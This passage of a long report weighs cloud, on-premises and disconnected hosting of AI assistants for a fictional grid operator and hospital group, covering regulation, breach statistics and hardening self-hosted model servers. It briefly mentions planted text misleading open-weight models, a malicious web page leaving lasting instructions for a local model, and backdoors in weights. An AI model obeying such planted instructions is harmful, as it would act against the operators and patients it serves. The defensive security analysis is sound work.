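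A cut link would be inconvenient but not disastrous, at least at first. According to AWS's *Thinking in terms of failure modes*, software already running on an Outpost keeps running and staff can reach it over the local network, but they can't start or stop anything, and software that depends on the region may fail. AWS's *Outposts rack maintenance* says the equipment stores its logs for up to seven days and may lose them after that.

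Logins are a less obvious weakness. A disconnected Outpost can't reach AWS's identity service, and for one kind of system AWS advises customers to prepare local certificates as a substitute. If requests to Claude in an AI Factory also need that service, nobody could use the model while the link is down, even if it is still running on site. A buyer should disconnect the link during an acceptance test and check whether the assistant still answers after an hour and after a day.

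Power failures matter more to an electricity distributor than to most AWS customers. AWS warns that Outposts equipment may not return to service automatically after a complete loss of power, and recommends having its support staff check the system. In a bad storm, the building could lose its grid supply and its outside connection at the same time. The distributor would need backup power for the equipment and a way to restore electricity to its customers without the assistant.

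### Offers with no outside link

Cornelißen notes that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes running Claude in an AI Factory with no network connection. Google, however, offers an air-gapped version of its Google Distributed Cloud, built to run without any connection to Google or the internet, and its Gemini models have been available on it since 2025. Microsoft offers disconnected operation for Azure Local, its on-site product. An operator can also build a disconnected system from an open-weight model and a server.

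An attacker on the internet cannot reach the management link or login console of a system on an isolated network. A stolen password is useless without access to that network. A backdoor that tries to download a program or send data to an outside address also fails. The remaining ways in are update files, documents people load, dishonest staff, and any laptop that someone connects to both networks.

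The isolation has to cover everyone who uses the assistant. If office staff query it from laptops that also receive email, the system is self-run hosting with a blocked internet connection, and an intruder on a laptop can still query it. Full isolation means separate screens in the control room or ward. The distributor could send historian data into the isolated network through a one-way transfer, and customers' outage reports would have to come in the same way or by hand. On-call doctors would not be able to use the assistant from home.

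Updates are slower too. If a technician carries in checked files on the first of each month, a patch released on the second waits about thirty days. The Swiss agency's advice to patch within 24 hours concerned internet-facing systems, and a flaw that no outsider can reach is less urgent. But an insider could still exploit it, as could a malicious document opened in the vulnerable software.

The supplier of a disconnected system can't repair it remotely, see that it is failing or turn it off. The supplier's inability to turn it off is an advantage if the operator worries about losing the supplier. Cornelißen points out that with AI Factories, a customer with the hardware on site could still lose the model through a change in terms or an export ban. A disconnected closed model's licence may still expire, so the contract should state what happens to a running system on that date.

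### What an open-weight model costs in capability

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. This gap matters to an operator if its task became possible only in those months. Drafting a note from a consultation, for example, was already the most common use of AI in US hospitals in 2025, and a good open-weight model from late 2026 can probably do it as well as the models used then.

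The gap is wider on long, unfamiliar tasks. In the live substation tests by Keppler and colleagues, specialised tools roughly halved the gap between the two open-weight models and GPT-5.1. Those tests measured skill at attacking a device, but a switching assistant also has to understand equipment and keep track of its state. The results suggest that a distributor can close part of the gap by giving the model better software.

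Whether a model is closed is also a poor indicator of its quality. In the Frenos planning tests, the strongest and weakest frontier models differed more from each other than either did from the best open-weight model.

Hardware can cost an operator more capability than the choice of an open-weight model does. The memory a model needs for its weights is roughly

number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

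The Qwen model in the medical injection tests has 27 billion parameters. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, it takes up 54 GB, which fits on one or two specialised chips. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 GB in the same format, or 500 GB if the operator compresses each parameter to half a byte and accepts some loss of quality. The strongest open-weight models are closer to a trillion parameters than to 27 billion. A utility that budgets for a single small server therefore can't run them, and the models it can run trail the best closed models by more than the published comparisons suggest.

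General benchmarks can't show whether the difference matters for a particular job. The distributor could take 200 past faults, remove the engineers' solutions and ask both models for a switching plan. Suppose the closed model gets 190 right and the open-weight model 180. If conventional grid software rejects every unsafe plan, the engineer would have to solve ten more faults by hand with the weaker model. Without that check, a tired engineer would be given 20 wrong plans instead of 10. The hospital group could run the same comparison on past consultations, with clinicians marking errors that would have changed a patient's treatment.

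A stronger model is worth more where mistakes are hard to check, such as one allergy missing from a summary of twenty years of patient records, than where the answer is short and another system can verify it. The test should also include planted text, because the open-weight models differ a great deal in how often it misleads them. The same kinds of false passage misled Llama almost twice as often as Qwen.

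### What the law permits

The rules on the grid, health records and AI mostly set duties for systems and data rather than requiring a particular kind of hosting. Some of those duties are much easier to meet with one kind of hosting than another.

In North America, the NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP) are mandatory for the bulk electric system, which generally means equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. They cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect that equipment within 15 minutes, and sort them into high, medium and low impact. The standards mostly exclude local distribution. One exception is a control system that can automatically disconnect 300 MW or more of customer load in an emergency. The fictional distributor's customers use about 800 MW, so it may own such a system.

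For high- and medium-impact systems, the standards require a utility to show auditors which people can physically reach the devices, that those people have passed background checks, and that it assesses new security patches at least every 35 days. This is nearly impossible with a service that moves work between thousands of shared computers, so utilities keep these systems out of the public cloud, even though the standards don't ban it outright. NERC opened a project in 2023 to write rules for third-party cloud services, but utilities have to comply with the existing rules until new ones take effect.

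Managed on-premises hosting solves only part of this problem. The utility can lock the room, but if only AWS staff may operate the equipment, it needs AWS's records to prove who had access and what they patched. Before signing a contract, the utility would need AWS to agree to provide those records, because the utility would be held responsible for any that were missing.

NERC CIP is more flexible about information than about control. The versions of two standards in force since January 2024 let utilities store protected system information, such as certain network diagrams, with a cloud provider. Utilities must control who can both obtain and use the information, and encryption can do this for stored files. But a model has to read the text unencrypted, so a method that satisfies an auditor for storage may not satisfy one for an assistant. Stewart and colleagues also stress that data moved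 to the cloud is still subject to NERC CIP.

US hospitals have more freedom because HIPAA, the health privacy law, allows patient data in the cloud if the provider signs a business associate agreement, a contract that makes it legally responsible for protecting the data. The US health department applies this rule even to a provider that stores only encrypted records and has no key. A company that manages an AI server inside the hospital may need the same agreement if its equipment holds patient data. A hospital that runs its own server must still assess the risks, and a contractor who can see records while repairing that server is also a business associate.

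In January 2025, the department proposed stricter security rules, including mandatory multi-factor authentication and a plan to restore critical systems within 72 hours. A hospital can include both in its contracts even if the rules don't require them.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component directly protects equipment or people, and the act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example. Tools used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. An assistant that suggests a route for power may not be one either, but software that decides whether a line is safe to energise while a crew is working probably is.

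The act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, so in the EU the hospital group's assistant would need different treatment for advising on triage than for drafting notes. The hospital would have to assign trained people to oversee a high-risk system and keep its logs for at least six months. The system's supplier has heavier duties, including documentation, risk management and protection against manipulated data. A hospital that builds its own triage tool from a general-purpose model can count as the supplier under the act, whether the model runs in the cloud or on site.

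The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council supported moving the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure safety and triage. For AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices, they supported 2 August 2028. Operators should confirm the dates in the current consolidated text of the act before relying on the extra time.

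### Hosting for the two cases

The distributor should run the assistant itself, on a server in its own building that can't open connections to the internet. The assistant's task is narrow, and conventional grid software can check each suggestion, so the distributor can accept a slightly weaker model. The assistant also reads material that would help an attacker plan an outage. Most importantly, the distributor needs the assistant during storms, when outside connections are most likely to fail.

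Historian data can reach the server through a one-way transfer, and staff can bring in new weights and updates after checking them on another machine. Full disconnection would add protection against an intruder on the office network, but it would make live outage reports harder to use and require separate screens. An AI Factory seems far too large for one assistant and would leave a management channel in place. The distributor should reconsider the whole design, including how the NERC CIP rules apply, if it later lets the assistant operate breakers.

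This choice depends on the distributor having at least two people who can patch the server, so that one can cover when the other is away. If it can't spare them, a well-managed cloud service would be safer than a server that nobody updates. The distributor should then keep detailed network diagrams out of the assistant and have engineers practise restoring power without it.

For the hospital group, cloud hosting is the better choice. Its doctors need access from home, an outside supplier already maintains the assistant, and the work is mostly drafting and reading text. Using a ready-made service also leaves the group with fewer computers to patch. In the US, the group would need a business associate agreement with every company that handles patient data. It should also limit each user's searches to the records that person is already allowed to see.

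A lost connection would stop the assistant in all four hospitals, but staff can work without it. The group should be able to switch off triage advice separately, because that function carries more clinical risk and, in the EU, more legal duties. An AI Factory would keep patient data in the building, but the group would need a suitable data centre and would still depend on AWS to run the equipment. A second internet line from another carrier would probably do more for the emergency departments, and it would also benefit the shared record system.

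## Whether cloud or self-run systems are breached more often

Both recommendations depend partly on how often attackers break into each kind of system. Nobody publishes such figures for AI model servers. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software that customers can either run themselves or have the supplier run in its own data centres. Microsoft sells email and document sharing in both forms, and attackers have broken into both.

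### Attacks on servers that customers ran

In July 2025, attackers began using newly discovered flaws to take over servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents within an organisation. The flaws affected only servers that customers ran themselves, not the cloud version, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company Eye Security dated the first attacks to about 18 July and soon counted at least 54 victims, including banks, universities and government bodies. Within a week, Eye Security had found about 400 compromised systems. One group of attackers later installed ransomware.

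Microsoft had patched closely related flaws on 8 July, but attackers found a way around those patches, and Microsoft released better ones by 21 July. Each customer then had to install the update, replace the server's cryptographic keys and restart its web software. If the keys were not replaced, an attacker who had already copied them could return after the update. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) lists SharePoint 2010 and 2013, which the company no longer supported, among the affected versions. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) told operators who could not turn on a particular malware scanner to disconnect their public-facing servers until a remedy was available. Customers of the cloud version did not have to take any of these steps.

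In an earlier and much larger case, Microsoft released emergency patches on 2 March 2021 for four flaws in Exchange Server, the email software that customers run themselves. Microsoft's cloud email service was not affected. Attackers had been using the flaws since at least early January, and many more groups began using them once the patches came out. Estimates put the number of victim organisations in the tens of thousands. Of roughly 400,000 servers that needed the update at the start of March, about 82,000 still lacked it on 12 March. Patching also did not remove backdoors that attackers had already installed. In April, a court allowed the FBI to delete such backdoors from hundreds of American servers whose owners had not removed them.

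### Attacks on the provider

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the person is, and signs it with a secret key so that other services can trust it. In 2023, a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read other people's email. The key dated from 2016 and worked for both consumer and business accounts, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*. The attackers had access to mailboxes in May and June, until the US State Department noticed them on 15 June and told Microsoft, which had blocked and replaced the key by the end of the month.

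The attackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary (Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*). The attackers chose these targets, but the key could have opened many more mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*).

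The second cloud case is a flaw that no attacker is known to have used. It was in Entra ID, the Microsoft service that checks logins to its cloud products and to many other companies' software. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema describes finding the flaw, which would have let him take administrator control of almost any Entra customer in the world, except perhaps those in separate national clouds. No security setting would have protected a customer. He reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later, and he published his account in September.

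Microsoft's records showed no sign of abuse. But an attacker could have used the flaw to read a customer's user list and security settings without leaving a log entry, though changing those settings would usually have left a trace. The lack of evidence is therefore only partly reassuring. Microsoft's notice told customers they did not need to do anything, and SecurityWeek criticises this for disguising how serious the flaw had been.

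Running a server on site would not necessarily have protected an operator. According to Mollema, the flaw gave access to any service that relies on Entra for logins, which may include an on-site model server.

| Case | Known victims | Who was exposed | Time to a fix | Who had to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | Tens of thousands of organisations | Owners of Exchange servers reachable from the internet | About two months after the first known attacks | Every customer |
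| Signing key, 2023 | 22 organisations | Potentially a large share of Microsoft's cloud email customers | About two weeks after detection | Microsoft |
| SharePoint, 2025 | At least 54 organisations in an early count | Owners of SharePoint servers reachable from the internet | About three days after the first known attacks | Every customer |
| Entra ID, 2025 | None known | Almost every customer | Three days after the report | Microsoft |

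Attackers harmed far more organisations through the self-run servers. Ransomware on a SharePoint server can also stop work, whereas the signing-key thieves wanted to read email and nobody lost the use of a mailbox. However, four famous cases from one company are not enough to estimate how often either kind of hosting is breached.

### Insurers' claims

Insurers have better data on rates because they know both how many customers they have and how many were attacked. Much of their evidence concerns VPN appliances, which are VPN gateways on a company's own premises. According to At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025), businesses with such a device were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with a cloud-based VPN or no VPN. At-Bay, an American cyber insurer, also sells the security monitoring it recommends as the remedy. Its *6 Key Findings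 from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* argues that cloud services are safer because the provider patches every customer's system at once.

The fourfold figure probably overstates the effect of hosting. A business with no VPN may have no office network worth attacking, so it is a poor comparison for one that needs remote access. The businesses may also differ in size. In 2024, At-Bay's customers with revenue above $100 million suffered ransomware about 5.5 times as often as those below $25 million. If larger companies are also more likely to own a VPN appliance, size alone could explain much of the gap, and At-Bay mentions no adjustment for it in its summaries.

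A second insurer, Coalition, which also has an incident response business, reports a similar ratio for a slightly different comparison. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) says Coalition's data covers more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, who made 1.54 claims per 100 policies in 2025. Organisations with a VPN login page open to the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident as those without one. Those with exposed remote desktop software, which lets someone control a computer from elsewhere, were three to eight times as likely. Coalition measured exposure to the internet, not where the equipment stood, so a self-run server that outsiders can't reach should carry less of this risk.

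At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) also attributes 14% of all claims in 2025 to attacks that began at a customer's vendor or client. These claims cost $145,000 on average, compared with $433,000 for attacks through remote access. The difference is clearer in the yearly ransomware figures, which are scaled so that all types of claim in 2021 add up to 100.

| Year | Ransomware on the policyholder's own systems | Ransomware at a vendor or client that harmed the policyholder |
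|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 | 2 |
| 2023 | 20 | 11 |
| 2024 | 24 | 16 |
| 2025 | 24 | 2 |

Attacks on companies' own systems rose slowly and then levelled off. Losses through suppliers jumped in 2023 and 2024, each time because of one large event, and fell by almost 90% in 2025, when there was no similar event. An operator that judged its suppliers by 2025 alone would underestimate the risk. These suppliers included more than cloud services. The 2023 event was an attack on MOVEit, file transfer software that many of the victims ran themselves.

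Attackers can also breach many companies' self-run systems around the same time when those companies use the same equipment. In 2025, a third of At-Bay's ransomware claims started with devices from one manufacturer, SonicWall. One criminal group, Akira, caused a 53% rise in ransomware claims in the second half of the year, mostly by attacking companies with those devices.

*Ranking Email Security Solutions*, an older At-Bay document, reports significantly fewer incidents among companies with cloud email than among those running their own email servers. Google distributes the document, which ranks Google's product first. The choice of cloud provider may also matter. In At-Bay's 2025 findings, Google's email customers made claims 29% less often than average and Microsoft's 13% more often, so Microsoft's rate was about 1.6 times Google's. Most of these claims involve messages that trick staff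 into sending money, which can happen without a break-in at either provider.

### Studies of breached organisations and hospitals

IBM's annual study of data breaches is the main 2026 source comparing the two kinds of hosting. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 30% of the breaches in the study involved data stored on the organisation's own premises, more than any other location and up from 28% in 2025. But those breaches cost the least, averaging $4.56 million, compared with $5.38 million for data in a public cloud.

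The 30% figure can't show how likely a breach is, because all 602 organisations in the study had suffered one, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). If 30% of breaches involved on-premises data, on-premises storage would be the safer choice if organisations kept half their data there, but much the riskier one if they kept a tenth. IBM sells systems that combine cloud and on-premises computing, and breaches of data spread across both were the most expensive in its study, at $5.39 million.

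Research on American hospitals comes closer to a fair test because it includes hospitals that had no breach. *Unraveling the Impact of Cloud Adoption on Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare* (Menon, Jung and Ngac, 2024) used data from 2011 to 2017 and found fewer breaches at hospitals that had adopted cloud applications. Hospitals that chose the cloud may have already differed from the others, so the researchers tried to correct for this. They modelled which hospitals adopt the cloud, then used the part of that choice the model couldn't explain as an extra variable when estimating breaches. The correction is only as good as the adoption model, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. An older study of companies worldwide, by a firm that analyses cyber risk for insurers, was less favourable to the cloud. CyberCube's *More cloudy less chance of data breach* used breaches from 2015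 to 2020 and concluded that greater use of the cloud did not guarantee fewer of them.

Marti (2024), in *Competition and Cybercrime*, studied how breaches spread between hospitals that share a supplier of health record software. An attacker who finds a flaw in software on hospitals' own servers must break into the hospitals one at a time, though each further attack takes little extra effort. On a shared cloud server, one attack can expose them all. Among about 4,200 hospitals, when the share of a supplier's other hospitals with a criminal breach rose by one percentage point, a hospital's own risk of such a breach rose by about 12%. The estimate is based on only 239 breaches, and it covers hospitals that run the supplier's software themselves as well as cloud customers. It suggests that sharing a supplier carries some risk wherever the software runs.

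Marti also found a reason to distrust counts of cloud breaches. Attackers broke into a cloud server belonging to Eye Care Leaders, which supplied health record software to eye clinics. The clinics reported the breach to the government separately, and not all of them named the supplier or mentioned its server. Anyone counting from those reports could mistake one cloud breach for several failures at individual clinics. Some cloud breaches may never be counted. American hospitals must disclose any breach affecting more than 500 patients, but a customer can report only what it or the provider has noticed.

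### Frequent breaches against wide ones

The evidence suggests that attackers break into self-run systems more often, but a single breach at a provider can affect more organisations. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 100 operators each run their own server, and each has a 5% chance of a breach per year, independently of the others. Alternatively, all 100 use one provider, which has a 0.5% chance per year of a breach that affects every customer.

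| | 100 separate servers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach for any one operator in a year | 5% | 0.5% |
| Average number of operators affected per year | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 |
| Chance of a year with no breach | 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Chance that all 100 are affected in one year | 0.05¹⁰⁰, effectively zero | 0.5% |

Each operator is a tenth as likely to be breached with the provider. But all 100 would be breached together about once in 200 years, and the chance of this happening at least once in 20 years is about 10% (1 − 0.995²⁰), which is high enough to plan for. With separate servers, more than ten operators would be breached in the same year only about once in 90 years.

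The better choice depends on how much more harm a breach does to each operator when all 100 are hit at once and can't help each other. If it does ten times as much, the two arrangements cause the same average harm (0.5 × 10 = 5). The shared provider does less harm than separate servers below that multiple and more above it. A regulator responsible for all 100 operators has more reason to worry about a simultaneous breach than a single hospital does, because the hospital mainly sees its own risk fall from 5% to 0.5%.

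The assumption of independence makes the separate servers look safer than they are. Exchange, SharePoint and SonicWall customers had their own equipment, yet attackers hit many of them within weeks. Suppose the 100 operators run the same software, and each year there is a 2% chance that someone finds a serious flaw in it and breaks into 40 of them before they can patch. This adds only 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 to the average of five breaches a year, but it means 40 operators are breached together about once in 50 years. The other 60 escape because they patched in time, disconnected the server or had never exposed it. Customers of a compromised provider have fewer ways to protect themselves, as the Entra flaw showed.

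A breach at a cloud provider doesn't necessarily affect every customer. The thieves with the signing key broke into only 22 organisations, and a provider that isolates its customers well can contain other attacks too. Large providers are still breached less often than self-run systems, which suffer frequent breaches that sometimes come in waves, but a rare breach at a large provider could reach nearly every customer.

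### How well the pattern applies to AI servers

The claim about breadth holds up better against the objections than the claim about frequency, because one signing key or identity service guards many customers. The claim about frequency depends on comparing organisations that differ in more than their hosting. Some that run their own servers may have older software, such as SharePoint 2010, or fewer people to maintain it. Others host their own systems because they have a skilled security team, so an average across both groups does not describe either one well.

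Unreported cloud breaches could narrow the gap in frequency, but they would have to be very common to reverse it. Two insurers with different customers found ratios between roughly three and four for exposed or self-run remote access, and the hospital study by Menon and colleagues found a gap in the same direction. For a typical organisation with internet-facing systems, self-run systems are probably breached more often, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

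None of this evidence comes from AI model servers, which differ in ways that could make breaches more or less likely. Unlike email servers and VPN appliances, a model server used only by staff on site doesn't need to accept connections from outside, although many owners have left theirs open to the internet anyway. But model-serving software is newer than Exchange, and few utilities or hospitals have years of experience maintaining it.

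The insurers' figures apply more directly to the VPN gateway the distributor's staff use than to a model server with no outside connections. Self-hosting the model is still defensible, but only if the distributor avoids internet exposure and slow patching, the conditions behind the self-run failures. An operator that cut its own risk to a quarter of the average would cancel out a fourfold advantage for the cloud. The hospital group needs outside access either way, so it has more to gain from a provider that patches quickly. It should ask which identity service controls access to the assistant and whether the same service also controls access to the shared record system. If it does, one flaw like the one in Entra could expose both.

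## Running a model on the operator's own premises

If the fictional distributor hosts its own assistant, its staff take on all the work from choosing which file to download to closing the last account the old server used.

### Obtaining and verifying the weights

Staff usually download an open-weight model from a public website as one or more very large files. They can mistakenly choose a copy from an account whose name resembles the developer's, or an attacker can replace a file after publication. To detect a changed file, staff compute its hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from the contents, and compare it with the hash the developer published. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash.

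Comparing a downloaded model file's hash with the published one helps only if the published hash comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Someone who takes over a web page can replace both the file and the hash beside it. A digital signature is stronger because the developer makes it with a secret key that should never be on the website. Many developers publish neither a hash nor a signature, in which case staff can download the file twice, a few weeks apart and over different connections, and check that the copies match. This would catch a file replaced between the downloads, but not one that was already bad at the first download.

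Compressing a model makes it harder to verify, because the compressed copy has a different hash from the developer's original. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of model servers open to the internet, found that 72% of the formats observed used compression that stores each parameter in about half a byte. A volunteer may have made the compressed copy. The distributor can avoid trusting that volunteer by downloading the original, verifying it and compressing it in-house.

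Some older model file formats can carry program code that runs as soon as the server loads the model, while newer ones such as safetensors hold only numbers and labels. An attacker can still use a file without code to exploit a mistake in the software that reads it. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) argues that Ollama, a popular free model server, is likely to have more of these flaws because it has to read several complicated formats.

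Once staff have approved a file, they should store it where the model server can read it but not change it, and check its hash again each time the model loads. A mismatch means the disk is failing or someone has altered the weights. This check cannot detect a backdoor that the publisher put in the weights.

### Installing the model server

A model server and the programs around it contain hundreds of packages written by different people. An attacker who compromises one package can reach everyone who installs it, including operators whose own defences are good. Attackers did this twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, a gateway that many organisations run between their applications and their models. A gateway handles logins, budgets and logs in one place, so it also holds the keys to every model and service behind it.

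On 24 March, attackers uploaded two infected versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. These versions searched the computer they ran on for passwords, cloud keys and database logins and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used to check its code. Attackers had compromised Trivy first and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

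LiteLLM estimates that the exposure lasted about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert to British health organisations, says PyPI blocked the packages at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check, so an operator should use that window, the longest of the three. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that this figure is reconstructed exposure and needs independent verification.

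Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were not affected because the image pins its packages. Pinning means naming an exact version of each package instead of accepting the newest. People who had never heard of LiteLLM could still be affected if another AI tool installed it without pinning a version. An operator therefore needs a list of every package on the server, including those installed by other software.

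After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system and began signing its images. On 21 October, attackers used that system to build and sign an infected version, 1.107.0, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. According to Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the official Docker labels, including "latest", also pointed to infected images for a few hours.

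The infected package stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and people downloaded it roughly 49,000 times. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. The first visible sign of a compromise is often a bill or a login alert from a different service.

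The distributor has one model and one application, so it probably doesn't need a gateway. If it installs one, pinning versions would prevent an automatic update to an infected release, and blocking the gateway's outgoing connections would prevent it from sending the keys out. Blocking connections protects the hospital group less if its gateway has to contact a cloud provider, although the group can limit the gateway to that provider's addresses.

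### Keeping strangers away from the server

Model servers often accept requests without a login because their developers expected only the owner to use them. Ollama, one such server, by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting lets other computers on the network use it. SentinelLABS, the research team at the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps the internet, investigated how many owners had opened their Ollama servers this way.

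Over 293 days, a study recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Most hosts came and went, and 36% appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Just over 48% of hosts listed the ability to call tools. According to SentinelLABS, the most serious risk in the study is a tool-using model that strangers can reach without a login.

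The tool figure is based on what Ollama lists a model as supporting, and many recent models support tool calls whether or not the owner has connected a tool. The study also does not count hosts by sector, so it does not show how many belong to power companies, water utilities or hospitals. By one classification, 56% were on telecom networks that serve homes and offices, where a small water utility with ordinary broadband would look much like a household. The researchers could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. They also did not measure how many hosts attackers had broken into.

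Later scans give very different totals. In February 2026, LeakIX found about 12,000 Ollama servers that required no credentials. In April, a search on the scanning service Shodan returned over 25,000, according to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a post on the blog insecurestack. The same search had returned 1,139 in September 2025, but part of the increase was probably because Shodan got better at recognising the software. In May, the security company Cyera put the number at roughly 300,000.

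These figures can't be combined into a trend because one scan counts every host seen over many months and another counts only those that answer on one day. Some of the hosts are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The best guide to growth is Censys's comparison of its own data, which found that exposed AI infrastructure grew 63% in nine months, while exposed industrial control systems grew 4% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*). Of 36,769 exposed AI services that Mysterium VPN found, only 2% required a login at the web connection (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*).

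Strangers quickly find model servers exposed to the internet. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) reports that the fraud detection company Vectoral put 14 decoy model servers online in late October and received the first malicious request within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests were only for information about the server, such as which models it had. Only 6% of the addresses ever sent a prompt for a model to answer, so an operator who monitors only for unusual prompts would miss most visitors.

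Rapid7, another security company, found better evidence of intrusion on 10 November. It read the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers, and 4,209 of them (54.8%) showed signs of outside access (Cornelißen, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, 2026). The signs included models fetched from unfamiliar addresses and model names that looked like an intruder's test marks. Some marks dated from June, so the servers' owners had either not noticed them or not acted for five months. On 55 servers, the names contained paths to files the intruders wanted, such as password stores, but the names do not show whether the intruders obtained them.

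Rapid7 also found that 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. When a user selects one of these models, the local server sends their prompt off-site. An operator that hosts its own models for privacy should turn the cloud feature off.

Staff can test for exposure by trying to contact their server from an outside connection, such as a phone with Wi-Fi off. A failed connection suggests the server is not exposed, but it may still be open at another address. Docker is a common cause of accidental exposure. Ollama's example for installing with Docker makes the server reachable from other machines, and Docker's traffic bypasses a firewall tool that many Linux administrators rely on. The distributor should therefore also block outside connections to the server at its main network firewall.

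A server can be at risk without being on the internet. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness in one setup of NVIDIA's agent software with Ollama. A malicious web page could use a visitor's browser to reach the local model server and leave lasting instructions for the model. The browser is already inside the network, so the firewall detects nothing unusual. The distributor should therefore require a login even on site and let the model server accept requests only from the assistant's application.

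If staff find a model that nobody on the team installed, they should disconnect the server, copy its logs and disk, use a clean computer to change every password and key the server held, and rebuild the server. Deleting the model alone isn't enough. If patient data may be involved, a hospital in the EU generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator.

### Administrators' and suppliers' logins

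An administrator can replace the model, read every user's questions and switch off the logs. Multi-factor authentication protects the administrator's login, but attackers can steal the credentials issued after login. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how attackers did this in October.

In May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental in-house tool. In October, the attacker used the key to get into the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the website that holds its source code. GitHub accepted the token without requiring a second proof of identity. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.

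LiteLLM's releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office. That same week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker used the two stolen tokens to do both. Two-person approval gives little protection if one account can turn it off, and Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed LiteLLM's rule anyway.

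For the distributor, this means giving the assistant's software its own account that can read three data sources and do nothing else. No script should run under an engineer's personal login. Administrators should make changes from a separate computer that doesn't receive email, using tokens that expire after a few hours.

An operator that runs its own servers still relies on suppliers, such as the company that repairs the hardware. Most large servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small second computer that allows remote maintenance even when the main machine is off. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium described a flaw that let attackers bypass the login on a widely used version of this controller's software, and by June CISA had listed it among flaws that attackers were using. An operator may lock down the model server but forget the controller, which has its own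 network socket and password. The controller should be on a separate maintenance network with no route to the internet.

A supplier's account should stay disabled until staff enable it for a particular job, and it should shut off automatically that evening. The supplier can connect through an intermediate computer that records the session. Staff can then look for supplier logins on days when no work was booked.

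### Patching the server

The most serious Ollama flaw of 2026, CVE-2026-7482, let someone without a password read parts of the server's memory. Ollama did not check the size stated in a model file. When a file overstated its size, the server also copied adjacent memory into a new model, which an attacker could then retrieve. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that this memory could contain other people's questions, the hidden instructions that accompany them, and settings that include passwords and keys. At the hospital group, the exposed memory might include part of a consultation and the login for the record system.

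Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February. On 25 February, Ollama's developers acknowledged it and shared a fix, which Cyera confirmed worked. Users got the fix in version 0.17.1; according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), the flaw affects only earlier versions. The public vulnerability record did not appear until 1 May, 65 days after the developers shared the fix, and Cyera published its account the next day. Cyera had warned the developers that users might not hurry to install an update not labelled as a security fix. Meanwhile, attackers could study the change because Ollama's code is public.

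In August 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which many companies use to run models at scale. The flaws could give an outsider without a login full control of the server. An attacker could then steal the model, change its answers or move on to other computers. NVIDIA had already fixed the flaws in version 25.07, so operators could patch as soon as they heard.

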